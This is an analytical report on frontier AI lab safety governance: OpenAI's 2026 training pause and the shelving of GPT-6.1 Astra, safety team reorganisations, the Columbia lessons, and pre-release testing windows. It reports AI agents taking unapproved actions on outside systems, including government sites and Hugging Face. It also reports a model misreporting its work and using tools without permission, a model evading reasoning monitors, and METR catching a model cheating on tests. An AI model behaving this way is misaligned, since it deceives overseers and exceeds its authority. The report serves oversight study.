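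OpenAI abandoned the model in that run, even though training had correctly penalised the behaviour. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced the pause on Friday 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. For example, agents had found developer keys for Education Department data and reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere. Lawmakers and technical experts were already pressing AI companies to slow down, but President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

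OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported on 24 October. The 11 days are counted from 20 September, when OpenAI had stopped only one training run, so the full pause was somewhat shorter.

OpenAI seems to have used the pause well. It had AI agents attack its own training systems, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company fixed these weaknesses and is now training its most capable models without internet access until it has safeguards it considers adequate. If OpenAI had paused only for appearances, it would have been less likely to find so many faults, or to announce them.

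### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

While that training was still on hold, OpenAI was preparing an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an upgrade that the pause did not cover. On 28 September, the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had scrapped the release. OpenAI confirmed this later that day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

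The Journal's report, which Mint carried, said that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, in that it wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done for the user. She said it also exceeded its authority more often, pushing ahead without asking permission and sometimes turning to outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

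Jain presented the second problem as a trade-off. Users want an agent that keeps working when it hits an obstacle, and GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy" than earlier models and better at finishing hard tasks unaided. But an agent that keeps going may be less likely to stop and ask. In the published remarks, Jain did not say who made the final decision or whether anyone in the company had argued for launching.

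The Preparedness Framework sets no limit on how often a model may mislead users about its work, although it requires safeguards against misaligned actions by models this good at hacking. The decision fits better with OpenAI's promise, after the GPT-4o sycophancy failure, to treat deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. If that promise guided the decision, the failure improved the company's process.

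OpenAI gave up less than the cancellation suggests. GPT-6 Astra was only 25 days old and remained on sale. On the day of the conference, the company added a section to that model's system card about "dots", new always-on agents that run on the model. It later sold a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* uses as a baseline for its successor. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a safety report for another, GPT-6.1 Terra.

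### What changed in GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after shelving its predecessor and two and a half to seven weeks after the planned October debut. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI says that on a test of long professional tasks, the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much to run.

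OpenAI had improved the safeguards around GPT-6.2 Astra. It had expanded its monitoring for misalignment, strengthened the containment of internal training and tests, and restricted who could use the version with fewer limits on hacking. When it found that the model was easier to jailbreak in some respects, it adjusted what the model would refuse.

There is less evidence that the model had become more honest. According to the system card, which thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This looks like a milder version of the dishonesty that was part of the reason OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Without published scores for that model, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI fixed most of the problem or became more willing to accept it.

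The new model also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi argues that OpenAI is losing ground if alignment scores only stay level, because the tests become more misleading as models improve. That seems right, though level scores are still better than the decline that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Restricted releases at Anthropic and Google

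Anthropic and Google have also held back models that are good at hacking, in their case by limiting who could use them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026) cites Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which Anthropic shared with selected partners through Project Glasswing. In April 2026, thezvi wrote that Anthropic was working with leading cybersecurity companies to fix thousands of previously unknown flaws that Mythos had found.

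Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's August slowdown may have been the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model because of hacking concerns. That is probably right if "slowing" means slowing development, but Anthropic had already limited the release of Mythos four months earlier.

Limiting access gives defenders a head start and still lets the company use its model and show it to important customers. The company therefore gives up less than it would by cancelling the release, particularly if it has too few chips to serve everyone. Restricting a specialised product like Google's means giving up even less, because most customers never needed it. As with Astra, the public accounts don't establish whether safety staff demanded these limits or executives proposed them.

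Anthropic, like OpenAI, disclosed incidents in 2026 in which its models took unapproved actions on other organisations' systems. OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, but no similar cancellation at Anthropic or Google seems to have become public. Perhaps none of their models failed badly enough. They may also have dropped models before outsiders had heard of them, and so received no credit for it. OpenAI's decision became news partly because a newspaper found out about it.

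### Why some launches stopped

| Decision | What the company knew | Public pressure over safety | What waiting would cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Nothing from the required review | Almost none | A later start for the new Bing | Went ahead |
| Bard, March 2023 | Reviewers' judgement that it was not ready | Some | More ground lost to ChatGPT | Went ahead with limits |
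| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Good metrics, uneasy testers | Little before launch | Delay to a routine update | Launched, then withdrawn |
| Downloadable model, July 2025 | No announced finding | Little | Attention lost to a rival's model | About three weeks late |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Measured hacking ability | Heavy | Delay to a flagship model | Delayed, then launched with limits |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Regressions in honesty and staying within authority | Heavy | Loss of an upgrade to a 25-day-old model | Shelved |

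Measurements seem to help safety teams make their case. Google's reviewers and the GPT-4o testers had only their judgement, and executives could reasonably think they were being overcautious. Jain could point to tests on which GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than the model it was meant to replace, which made it hard to call the new model an upgrade. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite measurements showing that it was harder to monitor, and Altman delayed the downloadable model without announcing any measurements.

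It may matter more whether the problem also makes the product worse. An agent that lies about its work and uses tools without permission annoys customers, so a sales team and a safety team could both want to hold it back. Customers mostly don't notice when a model becomes harder to monitor. The India and Bard cases fit this less neatly. An unreliable chatbot is a bad product too, but both companies were hurrying to enter a new market.

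The cost of waiting supports the same conclusion. OpenAI cancelled a modest upgrade to a model it had just released, but only delayed the flagship itself, which had revenue depending on it. A company can also be more relaxed about an update it can withdraw in a day than about a model that people can download and keep.

Public pressure is the hardest factor to separate from the others. OpenAI's delay, both training pauses and the cancellation came within three months of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's tests and monitors had also improved by then, so these cases can't show whether public pressure or the better tests and monitors mattered more.

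### Authority or outside pressure

The best evidence that safety teams had real authority comes from GPT-6.1 Astra and the September pause. OpenAI's own researchers found the faults in the model, and its monitors caught the agent that got online. The company could perhaps have kept quiet about both and carried on. Instead it gave up days of frontier training and an upgrade it had planned to sell within weeks.

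But OpenAI also had good reasons to look careful in late September. It was warning government agencies about its agents, and its chief executive was publicly calling for the industry to slow down. Releasing a more deceptive model that week would have been embarrassing if the test results had later come out. A safety team doesn't need much formal power to win an argument in that situation, because the press office is likely to support it.

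A better test would be a case in which safety staff wanted to stop a launch, senior executives wanted to go ahead, and the staff won. None of the public accounts from 2026 describes such a disagreement. They do show that OpenAI's leadership was willing to stop when safety staff brought it bad results during a very bad summer. The reviewers of Bard did not get that response. It would be much more reassuring if OpenAI held back a popular and profitable model in a quiet year, over a danger its customers would never notice.

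## Where the safety team sits in the company

Whether safety staff can win an argument with senior executives depends partly on whom they report to. If a safety team reports to the head of research, the person whose models it has to criticise also controls its chips, staff and promotions. The Superalignment team was in roughly this position in 2024, when OpenAI's vice president of research told it that its requests for compute had been refused.

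The power to reassign people may matter even more than the budget, because outsiders rarely notice when a company uses it. Journalists and regulators will probably ask questions if a company fires its head of safety, but they may not ask any for months if it offers that person an interesting job in another part of the company. By then, the rest of the safety team will have decided for themselves why it happened.

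Objections also get lost as they pass up through layers of management. In August 2026, OpenAI's leads for biological and chemical risk, hacking and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Jain's teams came under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, who reported to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, according to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. If each of these three managers passes on 80% of the objections they receive and drops those that seem minor, only about half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%) will get past Chen, even though every manager has behaved reasonably.

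The Safety Advisory Group offers another route, but OpenAI's leadership appoints its members. A direct line from the safety lead to the board would avoid the filtering, but the directors would then have to deal with some objections that an expert could have settled quickly.

### Two years of reorganisations at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. In July 2024, two months after dissolving the Superalignment team, OpenAI moved the head of Preparedness, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning. It did not announce the move publicly. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". That may be a slight exaggeration, since John Schulman and Lilian Weng also had senior safety jobs that summer and sat with Mądry on the Safety and Security Committee.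 Schulman and Weng had both left OpenAI by November.

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over Preparedness and ran it for about eight months. In spring 2025 he gave up management to become an intern on a team working on healthcare uses of AI. This looks like a personal choice, as Candela wrote about wanting to build things again after years away from code. But OpenAI also spread preparedness work across several teams and gathered "all governance" under the Safety Advisory Group, which Sandhini Agarwal then chaired.

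Between those two changes, OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team, which worked on whether the company and the world were prepared for AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024. He wrote in his farewell message, which The Obsolete Newsletter reproduced, that the team's economists would move under OpenAI's new chief economist and the other staff would join various teams. They could presumably continue much of their work. But Brundage had advised executives and the board on what OpenAI still needed to do, and after the breakup no team had that as its main job.

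Some of the projects went to Mission Alignment, a team that Joshua Achiam was building. OpenAI disbanded that team too, in early 2026, and moved its seven employees elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became "chief futurist" and resigned in July. OpenAI had created the team to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AI benefits everyone, and seven people with that task probably had little power over launches. Its end was therefore less important than news reports suggest when they call it the successor to Superalignment.

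In July 2026 OpenAI went further and merged its safety and research teams under Glaese. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems for two years, announced his departure, and Agarwal left the same month. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* counts this as the second such merger in less than two years. Chen had already been responsible for both capability and safety since March 2025, according to heise online's *All about global growth*. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) quotes a source who saw that summer's executive departures as an overdue clearing-out of underperformers. It also cites a Wired report that the reorganisation of the alignment teams was messy, at a time when OpenAI's models were breaking into other companies' systems.

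The argument over whether OpenAI disbanded Preparedness at the end of July is mostly about what to call the change. The Financial Times reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over biological risk and hacking, and OpenAI does not dispute this. Constantin thought the important change was that no single team now had an overview of all the risks. OpenAI replied that every lead reports to Jain, so one person has that overview. It is less clear whether Jain has staff dedicated to combining the leads' findings.

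OpenAI had plausible reasons for each of these changes. Gizmodo suggests that in an immature industry, the points where a company needs safety checks may keep changing. But frequent reorganisation disrupts safety work even when nobody intends harm, because a new safety lead has to learn which executives will listen, which promises the company has made and which test results from previous launches are still unresolved.

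### The case for integration and the case against

In the memo announcing the merger, Chen argued that integrating safety with model development would give it "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. This is a good argument, because by the time a finished model reaches a separate safety team, the company has already spent the money to train it and missed the chance to make many of the easier fixes. A safety researcher who works beside the people designing a model's rewards can tell them that the model is learning to cheat, and they may be able to change the rewards that week.

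OpenAI's newer rules depend on this sort of access. They require evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and OpenAI also evaluates during training how reliably monitors can detect a model's mistakes or unsafe behaviour. Outsiders who received only the final model could not gather that evidence or run those evaluations.

Critics answer that a safety team inside research has less power to delay or block what research produces. Glaese is responsible for both safety and research, so when safety and speed conflict, one person can decide privately, and there may be no record that anyone objected. If safety had its own executive, at least someone else would have to hear that executive's objection before overruling it.

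Chen also told Wired that OpenAI was training models much faster and had shortened its release cycles, which had made safety work harder to coordinate. Chen gave this as a reason to bring the teams together, but it is also a reason to give someone outside research the power to slow things down.

OpenAI's record does not settle the dispute. The Superalignment team depended on research executives for its chips, so its failure to get them is weak evidence of how an independent team would do. The best evidence for Chen is that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra about two months after the merger, though public pressure may also explain that decision.

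Anthropic told Mint that safety work runs through all its key teams, so it also integrates much of this work. In October 2024 it made Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who must approve launches. The critics' complaint about Glaese's two responsibilities also applies to Kaplan's. Google had a separate AI governance group when it launched Bard in 2023, but the group did not help much because it could only advise. xAI planned to make named employees responsible for particular risks, but too little is public about whom they report to for a useful comparison.

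A company could fairly easily collect better evidence. If Chen is right, safety staff now get access to models earlier and change more training runs than they did before July 2026. If the critics are right, staff now raise fewer objections, or more of their objections fail. A fall in objections could mean either that researchers were fixing problems sooner or that staff had given up complaining. Outside testers could help distinguish these explanations by counting serious faults in the released models. If faults fell along with objections, integration would probably be working, but if faults rose, the critics would probably be right.

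It would also help to know what happened to the people who objected. If most of them had moved to other work within a year, their colleagues would have noticed. Outside assessors began working inside OpenAI in November 2026, but they are unlikely to answer this question because their first assignments concern the models and safeguards, not the treatment of staff.

### What went wrong at NASA

David Robinson, who oversaw OpenAI's safety reports until 2026, wants AI companies to copy the redundancy of nuclear plants and busy airports, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. NASA is a closer comparison for reporting lines, because investigators there studied what happens when a programme pays for its own safety checks.

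On 1 February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had hit its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

NASA's shuttle programme planned to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. SlashGear's *The Columbia Disaster* explains that NASA had set the date with Congress in 2001 to ease worries about a station that was late and over budget. SpaceRef describes a workforce so fixed on the goal that it had its own screen saver. Admiral Harold Gehman, who chaired the Columbia accident investigation, recalled that when investigators asked about schedule pressure, every manager denied it and every ordinary worker reported a lot of it (quoted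 in Cowing 2003, *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*). An AI executive's assurance that launch dates don't affect safety work is therefore weak evidence unless the testers agree.

While Columbia was in orbit, engineers used a computer model to estimate the damage from the foam, which was about 400 times larger than the objects the model could handle. Their initial briefing took 40 minutes, and the mission managers discussed it for three minutes. Other engineers wrote worried emails that never reached those managers. NASA's safety staff attended the relevant meetings but were largely silent.

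The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed this silence partly on funding. The shuttle programme "bought" safety services from NASA's centres, so the safety experts' livelihoods depended on the programme they oversaw. They also couldn't afford their own detailed analysis, so the other side in any meeting almost always had more information. One official at the Johnson Space Center held four overlapping roles and had to independently assess work they had directed themselves.

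After the shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, a presidential commission recommended that NASA create a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but didn't give it that authority. Four years later, government auditors found that the safety offices at NASA's centres still got most of their money from the activities they oversaw. An AI company that changes its safety staff's titles but not who pays them should expect a similar result.

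In 2003, the investigators recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority. It would set the shuttle's technical requirements, and only it could grant exceptions. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify that each shuttle was ready to fly. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, one of the investigators, in remarks Warwick reported.

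The investigators based this partly on the US Navy, which had operated nuclear reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Navy managers responsible for cost and schedule don't control technical authority or funding for safety. The director of the Navy's reactor programme serves for at least eight years, compared with about eight months for OpenAI's second head of Preparedness. The investigators also cited the Aerospace Corporation, which independently verifies that Air Force rockets are ready to launch. Those rockets failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones, though the two groups probably differed in other ways.

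However, the investigators also criticised NASA for separating system safety engineering from mainstream engineering, which left safety engineers too weak to influence the shuttle's design. Chen makes a similar argument. On the Navy's reactors, the engineers who set the technical requirements are also responsible for safety. The lesson for AI companies is to integrate safety work with the rest of engineering, while keeping control of its funding and the power to grant exceptions away from whoever has to meet the launch date.

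Making a safety team independent does not remove schedule pressure. *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says* reports that three years after the accident, the agency was again hurrying to finish the space station and had delivered a redesigned fuel tank to the launch site before tests on it were complete.

### How far the comparison goes

At OpenAI, as at NASA before the Columbia accident, the people responsible for the schedule also control the safety staff's resources and decide which risks to accept. If OpenAI had a technical authority, the chief executive would need its consent to launch a model whose safeguards fell short. Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years without destroying one, so NASA managers came to treat it as a maintenance problem. After a dozen uneventful model launches, managers at an AI company may likewise see a tester's warning as fussiness.

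The comparison is weaker for technical requirements. NASA's engineers could specify what a part should withstand and test it. There is no agreed limit on how often a model may deceive its user, and no reliable way to measure deception by a model that can detect that it is being tested. An authority responsible for these requirements would first have to write them and allow for a lot of uncertainty. It would also have less time. The shuttle flew 87 missions in the almost 15 years before the accident, about six a year with much the same vehicle. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, and had to assess a different model.

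An AI model can also do damage long before launch. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of an internal test, so an authority that only checked whether models were ready to launch would have stepped in too late. Such an authority would also need a say over training runs and internal use, which is another reason to keep safety staff close to research.

The funding is probably the hardest part to copy. NASA's headquarters could pay for an authority outside the shuttle programme, but at an AI company the head office is usually the part most eager to launch. OpenAI's closest equivalent is the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, joined the board and this committee in September 2026. A day later, he warned that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable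 level (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). To do the job the investigators wanted done at NASA, the committee would need its own engineers and a guaranteed supply of chips. Otherwise it would have to judge OpenAI's models mainly on evidence from people who work for Chen.

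## How much time evaluators get before a release

Even a safety team that has its own budget and reports directly to the board has to test each model in the time the company leaves before launch. OpenAI gave testers about six months with GPT-4. Since 2024, most evaluation periods disclosed by companies and testers have lasted between three days and three weeks.

### What testers do with the time

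Testers need access to several things before they can start. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, received the final checkpoint, a version without safeguards, the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software. If any of these arrives late, the testers have less time for the evaluation.

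Evaluators also need tests that the model can't already pass. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, that the model had reached the top of all its current hacking evaluations, so the company could no longer use them to track progress. To replace such a test, somebody has to write new tasks, check that they are solvable and build a safe place to run them.

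Testers then try to draw out the model's full ability, which they call elicitation. A model often does much better with good tools and instructions. In one of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, Opus 4.6 did more than twice as well with an experimental scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of its work) as with the standard one. A tester who had time to try only the standard scaffold would have measured less than half of what the model could do.

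Evaluators need experts to answer some questions, and must book those experts weeks ahead. For other questions, they need a fine-tuned variant, which is a copy of the model with extra training in a dangerous subject. Fine-tuning shows what a determined attacker might get out of the model, but it requires special datasets as well as compute.

Interpreting the results can take longer than running the tests. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR wanted to estimate the length of task that the model could complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours if it discarded those attempts,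 with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours for the last figure. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It still concluded, partly from other scores that OpenAI shared, that the model fell short of the Critical level for AI self-improvement.

The company has to fix the flaws that testers find, and the testers have to check that each fix works and hasn't broken anything else. If they find a serious flaw on the last day, the company has to either launch with it or delay the release.

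When a company shortens the time for testing, the first work to be dropped is usually the work that depends on people or extra training: fine-tuned variants, new tests, expert trials and retesting. Automated question sets are kept because they can run overnight. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and a second two days later. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, reports that Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time to develop. A rushed evaluation can therefore be quite good at showing that a new model resembles older ones, but it is poor at finding a danger that nobody has written a test for.

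### Testing a version that customers won't get

When testers start early on a snapshot of a model, the last weeks of training can change something they have already checked. Anthropic found that some snapshots of Opus 4.6 did better on biological and chemical weapons tests, and others on hacking or autonomy. It included the scores from every snapshot in its final assessment, and for many dangerous abilities it reports the highest score. This policy is sensible because it is more likely to overstate a danger than to miss one.

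Not every test used the final version, however. Anthropic ran an experiment to check whether Opus 4.6 was hiding information in the wording of its reasoning, but used an earlier snapshot because the experiment took so many resources that this was "expedient". The company expected similar results from the released model, since most of the reinforcement learning was already complete.

A later checkpoint of a model can be considerably more dangerous than an earlier one. In May 2026, a month after Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview, the UK AI Security Institute tested a newer checkpoint of the model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes the institute's finding that this version broke through a simulated network called Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done so before. Both checkpoints had the same name, so anyone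 relying on the first result would have underestimated the model within weeks.

Sometimes the tested version is more capable than the released one. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released in November 2026. The test therefore probably overstated the released model's danger, at least for that ability.

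OpenAI says its checkpoints are nearly identical to its final models, but a former technical employee told the Financial Times that testing checkpoints instead of the final model was bad practice. OpenAI could settle whether the difference matters with fairly little effort by repeating a sample of the tests on each released model and publishing both sets of scores.

### From six months to a few days

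OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched the model in March 2023. A person familiar with the work, quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, said some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. That July, a Washington Post story carried by the Sun Journal reported that testers had squeezed the framework's evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. Before the tests began, the company had already invited staff to a launch party. Three people familiar with the matter said that some of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders, and one of the three said, "We basically failed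 at the process."

A member of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, gave the Post a more favourable account, saying that a week was enough to finish the tests, although the timing had been "squeezed". In April, the team member realised that time would be short and agreed a fallback plan with Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and other leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team practised the tests in advance and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.

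OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful, and promised more time in future. The preparedness representative said the team had concluded, "Let's not do it again."

The employees who complained expected GPT-4o to pass, and nothing in the Post's story suggests that the tests missed a catastrophic danger. Outside red-teamers had also been probing versions of the model since early March, so the single week covers only the framework's evaluations. The fallback plan was a good idea because it let the test results influence which model OpenAI released. But the plan didn't change the launch date, which OpenAI had set before it knew the results, so the advisory group had to fit its review into the time that remained.

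OpenAI's testing windows were still short in 2025. That April the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its latest models (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) summarises the report). Some had less than a week to test o3, a reasoning model, before its expected launch. A person who had worked on testing o3 said that "we had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important". The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had promised to test fine-tuned versions of its models but had done so only for older, less capable ones.

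OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also argued that there was no standard requirement for steps such as fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented what it did.

METR had more than "just days" to test o3, which came out that month, and the smaller o4-mini. The o3 system card gave the testing period as 15 days, and METR described it as three weeks. The "just days" account is probably right too, which would mean that different testers got very different amounts of time for the same launch.

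In the same month, OpenAI also announced that it would stop testing models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). It planned to rely instead on its terms of service and on monitoring for misuse after launch.

### Windows and release dates in 2026

No company publishes a complete list of how much time evaluators had before each release. miclchen used Claude Opus 4.6 to collect the figures that system cards and testers had disclosed up to April 2026, then spot-checked the result. The table combines part of that list with the cases above and later cases.

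| Model and launch | Who tested | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | OpenAI staff and outside experts | About six months |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI's preparedness team | One week |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Mostly one week |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days to three weeks |
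| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Under a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, on two checkpoints |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | None |

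The rows are not all comparable. The six months for GPT-4 covers a whole testing programme, while most of the later figures are for one outside group, and the company's own staff may have had the model for longer. Even so, the windows did not return to their earlier length after 2024. METR's three weeks with GPT-5 was the longest that miclchen found for a recent model. Anthropic's windows were as short as OpenAI's, and in the card for Sonnet 4.5 Anthropic described its arrangement with outside testers as "fairly short notice". Google DeepMind has a single entry in miclchen's list, for Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024, when outside groups had the model for "a number of weeks".

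Anthropic gave American organisations access to Mythos 5.1 before release but declined to give it to the UK institute, according to a Financial Times report covered in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The institute had not previously missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, and Anthropic had not explained the decision to ITPro by the time of publication. The institute did test GPT-6 Astra before its launch that week. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported that the institute was also among the testers of Anthropic's next models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

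Companies now release models so often that long evaluation windows would overlap. Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026, according to the independent tester Artificial Analysis. A single group of evaluators that spent 20 working days on each, the minimum that the European Union's code of practice considers appropriate for most such tests, would need 16 weeks to test them one after another. Some releases are variants of a model that testers already know. These need less work, but testers still have to establish that they are no more dangerous than the original.

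One way to keep up with frequent releases is to assess only what has changed. In its risk assessment for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic goes through the arguments it made for earlier models and asks whether the new one weakens any of them. thezvi accepts that frequent releases more or less force this approach, but worries that Anthropic will dismiss each small change until the original argument no longer holds. A periodic assessment from scratch would guard against that. David Robinson made a similar complaint in The Indian Express about OpenAI, which he said "sprints from one launch to the next".

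A company that held a model back for six months of testing would be launching something out of date. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and The Decoder reported in May that the newest models had exceeded that trend. At that rate, the best models can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long after six months, but only about 15% longer after four weeks. Competition is therefore a good reason not to return to the six months GPT-4 got, but a much weaker reason to give testers three days instead of four weeks.

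### What a longer window is worth

Suppose that a model has a flaw that would take testers 60 days to find on average, and that on each day of searching they have the same chance of finding it. The probability that they find it within *T* days is

1 − exp(−*T*/60).

This probability is about 11% with a 7-day window and about 95% with a 180-day window. If automation makes testing ten times faster, the probability for 7 days rises to about 69%. So OpenAI's reply to the Financial Times could be partly right, but testing would have to become nearly 26 times faster for a 7-day window to give the same probability as 180 days does now.

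Real flaws don't follow this rule because some are easy to find and others are very hard. Automation mostly helps with the easy ones. If half of a model's flaws take 5 days to find on average and half take 115, the overall average is still 60.

| Flaws found | 7 days | 7 days, with easy flaws ten times faster to find | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy flaws | 75% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Hard flaws | 6% | 6% | 79% |
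| All flaws | 41% | 53% | 90% |

In this version, testers find 41% of the flaws in a week, much more than the simple formula implied, but nearly all of them are easy ones. Automation raises the total to 53% but finds no more of the hard flaws. A company could truthfully report that its testers catch more problems in a week than before, even though they would still have almost no chance of catching the kind that took two months to find in GPT-4.

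The formula also assumes that the search starts on the first day. If testers need 5 days to build the right test, a 7-day window leaves 2 days of searching, and the probability falls from 11% to about 3%. The same 5 days make almost no difference to a 180-day window. Preparing before the model arrives therefore helps a lot, which is why the GPT-4o team's dry runs were worthwhile, but testers can only prepare for dangers they expect.

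The GPT-4 report doesn't explain why the model's dangerous capabilities took two months to appear. A week of testing might have revealed a few if testers found them by chance, but would have revealed none if nobody knew how to look for them until the second month. The second explanation seems more likely because the model was new to everyone.

Some questions can't be answered by giving evaluators more time before a release. METR took it as a good sign that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI's monitoring caught it. But METR wrote that if a later model behaved better, it could not tell from an ordinary pre-release evaluation whether the model had improved or had learned to avoid detection. To find out, testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems. METR has tried something closer to this at Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. One of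 METR's red-teamers spent three weeks there working out how a malicious Claude might start an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company. That work was not tied to a launch date.

### Late reports and models that help test themselves

Deadlines also affect the safety reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card, its equivalent of a system card, 22 days later. Google called the release experimental and said it had tested the model beforehand. But it opened the model to free users of its Gemini app within days, so the model was widely available despite the experimental label.

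Other companies have also published safety reports late or not at all. OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card in August 2024, almost three months after the launch, and published none for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying the model was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and its model card about six weeks later. Anthropic usually publishes its cards on time, but its report on the risk of Opus 4.6 sabotaging work came out on 10 February 2026, five days after the model.

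Publishing the report a few days after launch does little harm if the company finished the tests before launch and is only tidying the text, but outsiders can't tell whether it did. Requiring the report on launch day also gives staff a reason to insist on finishing the tests by then.

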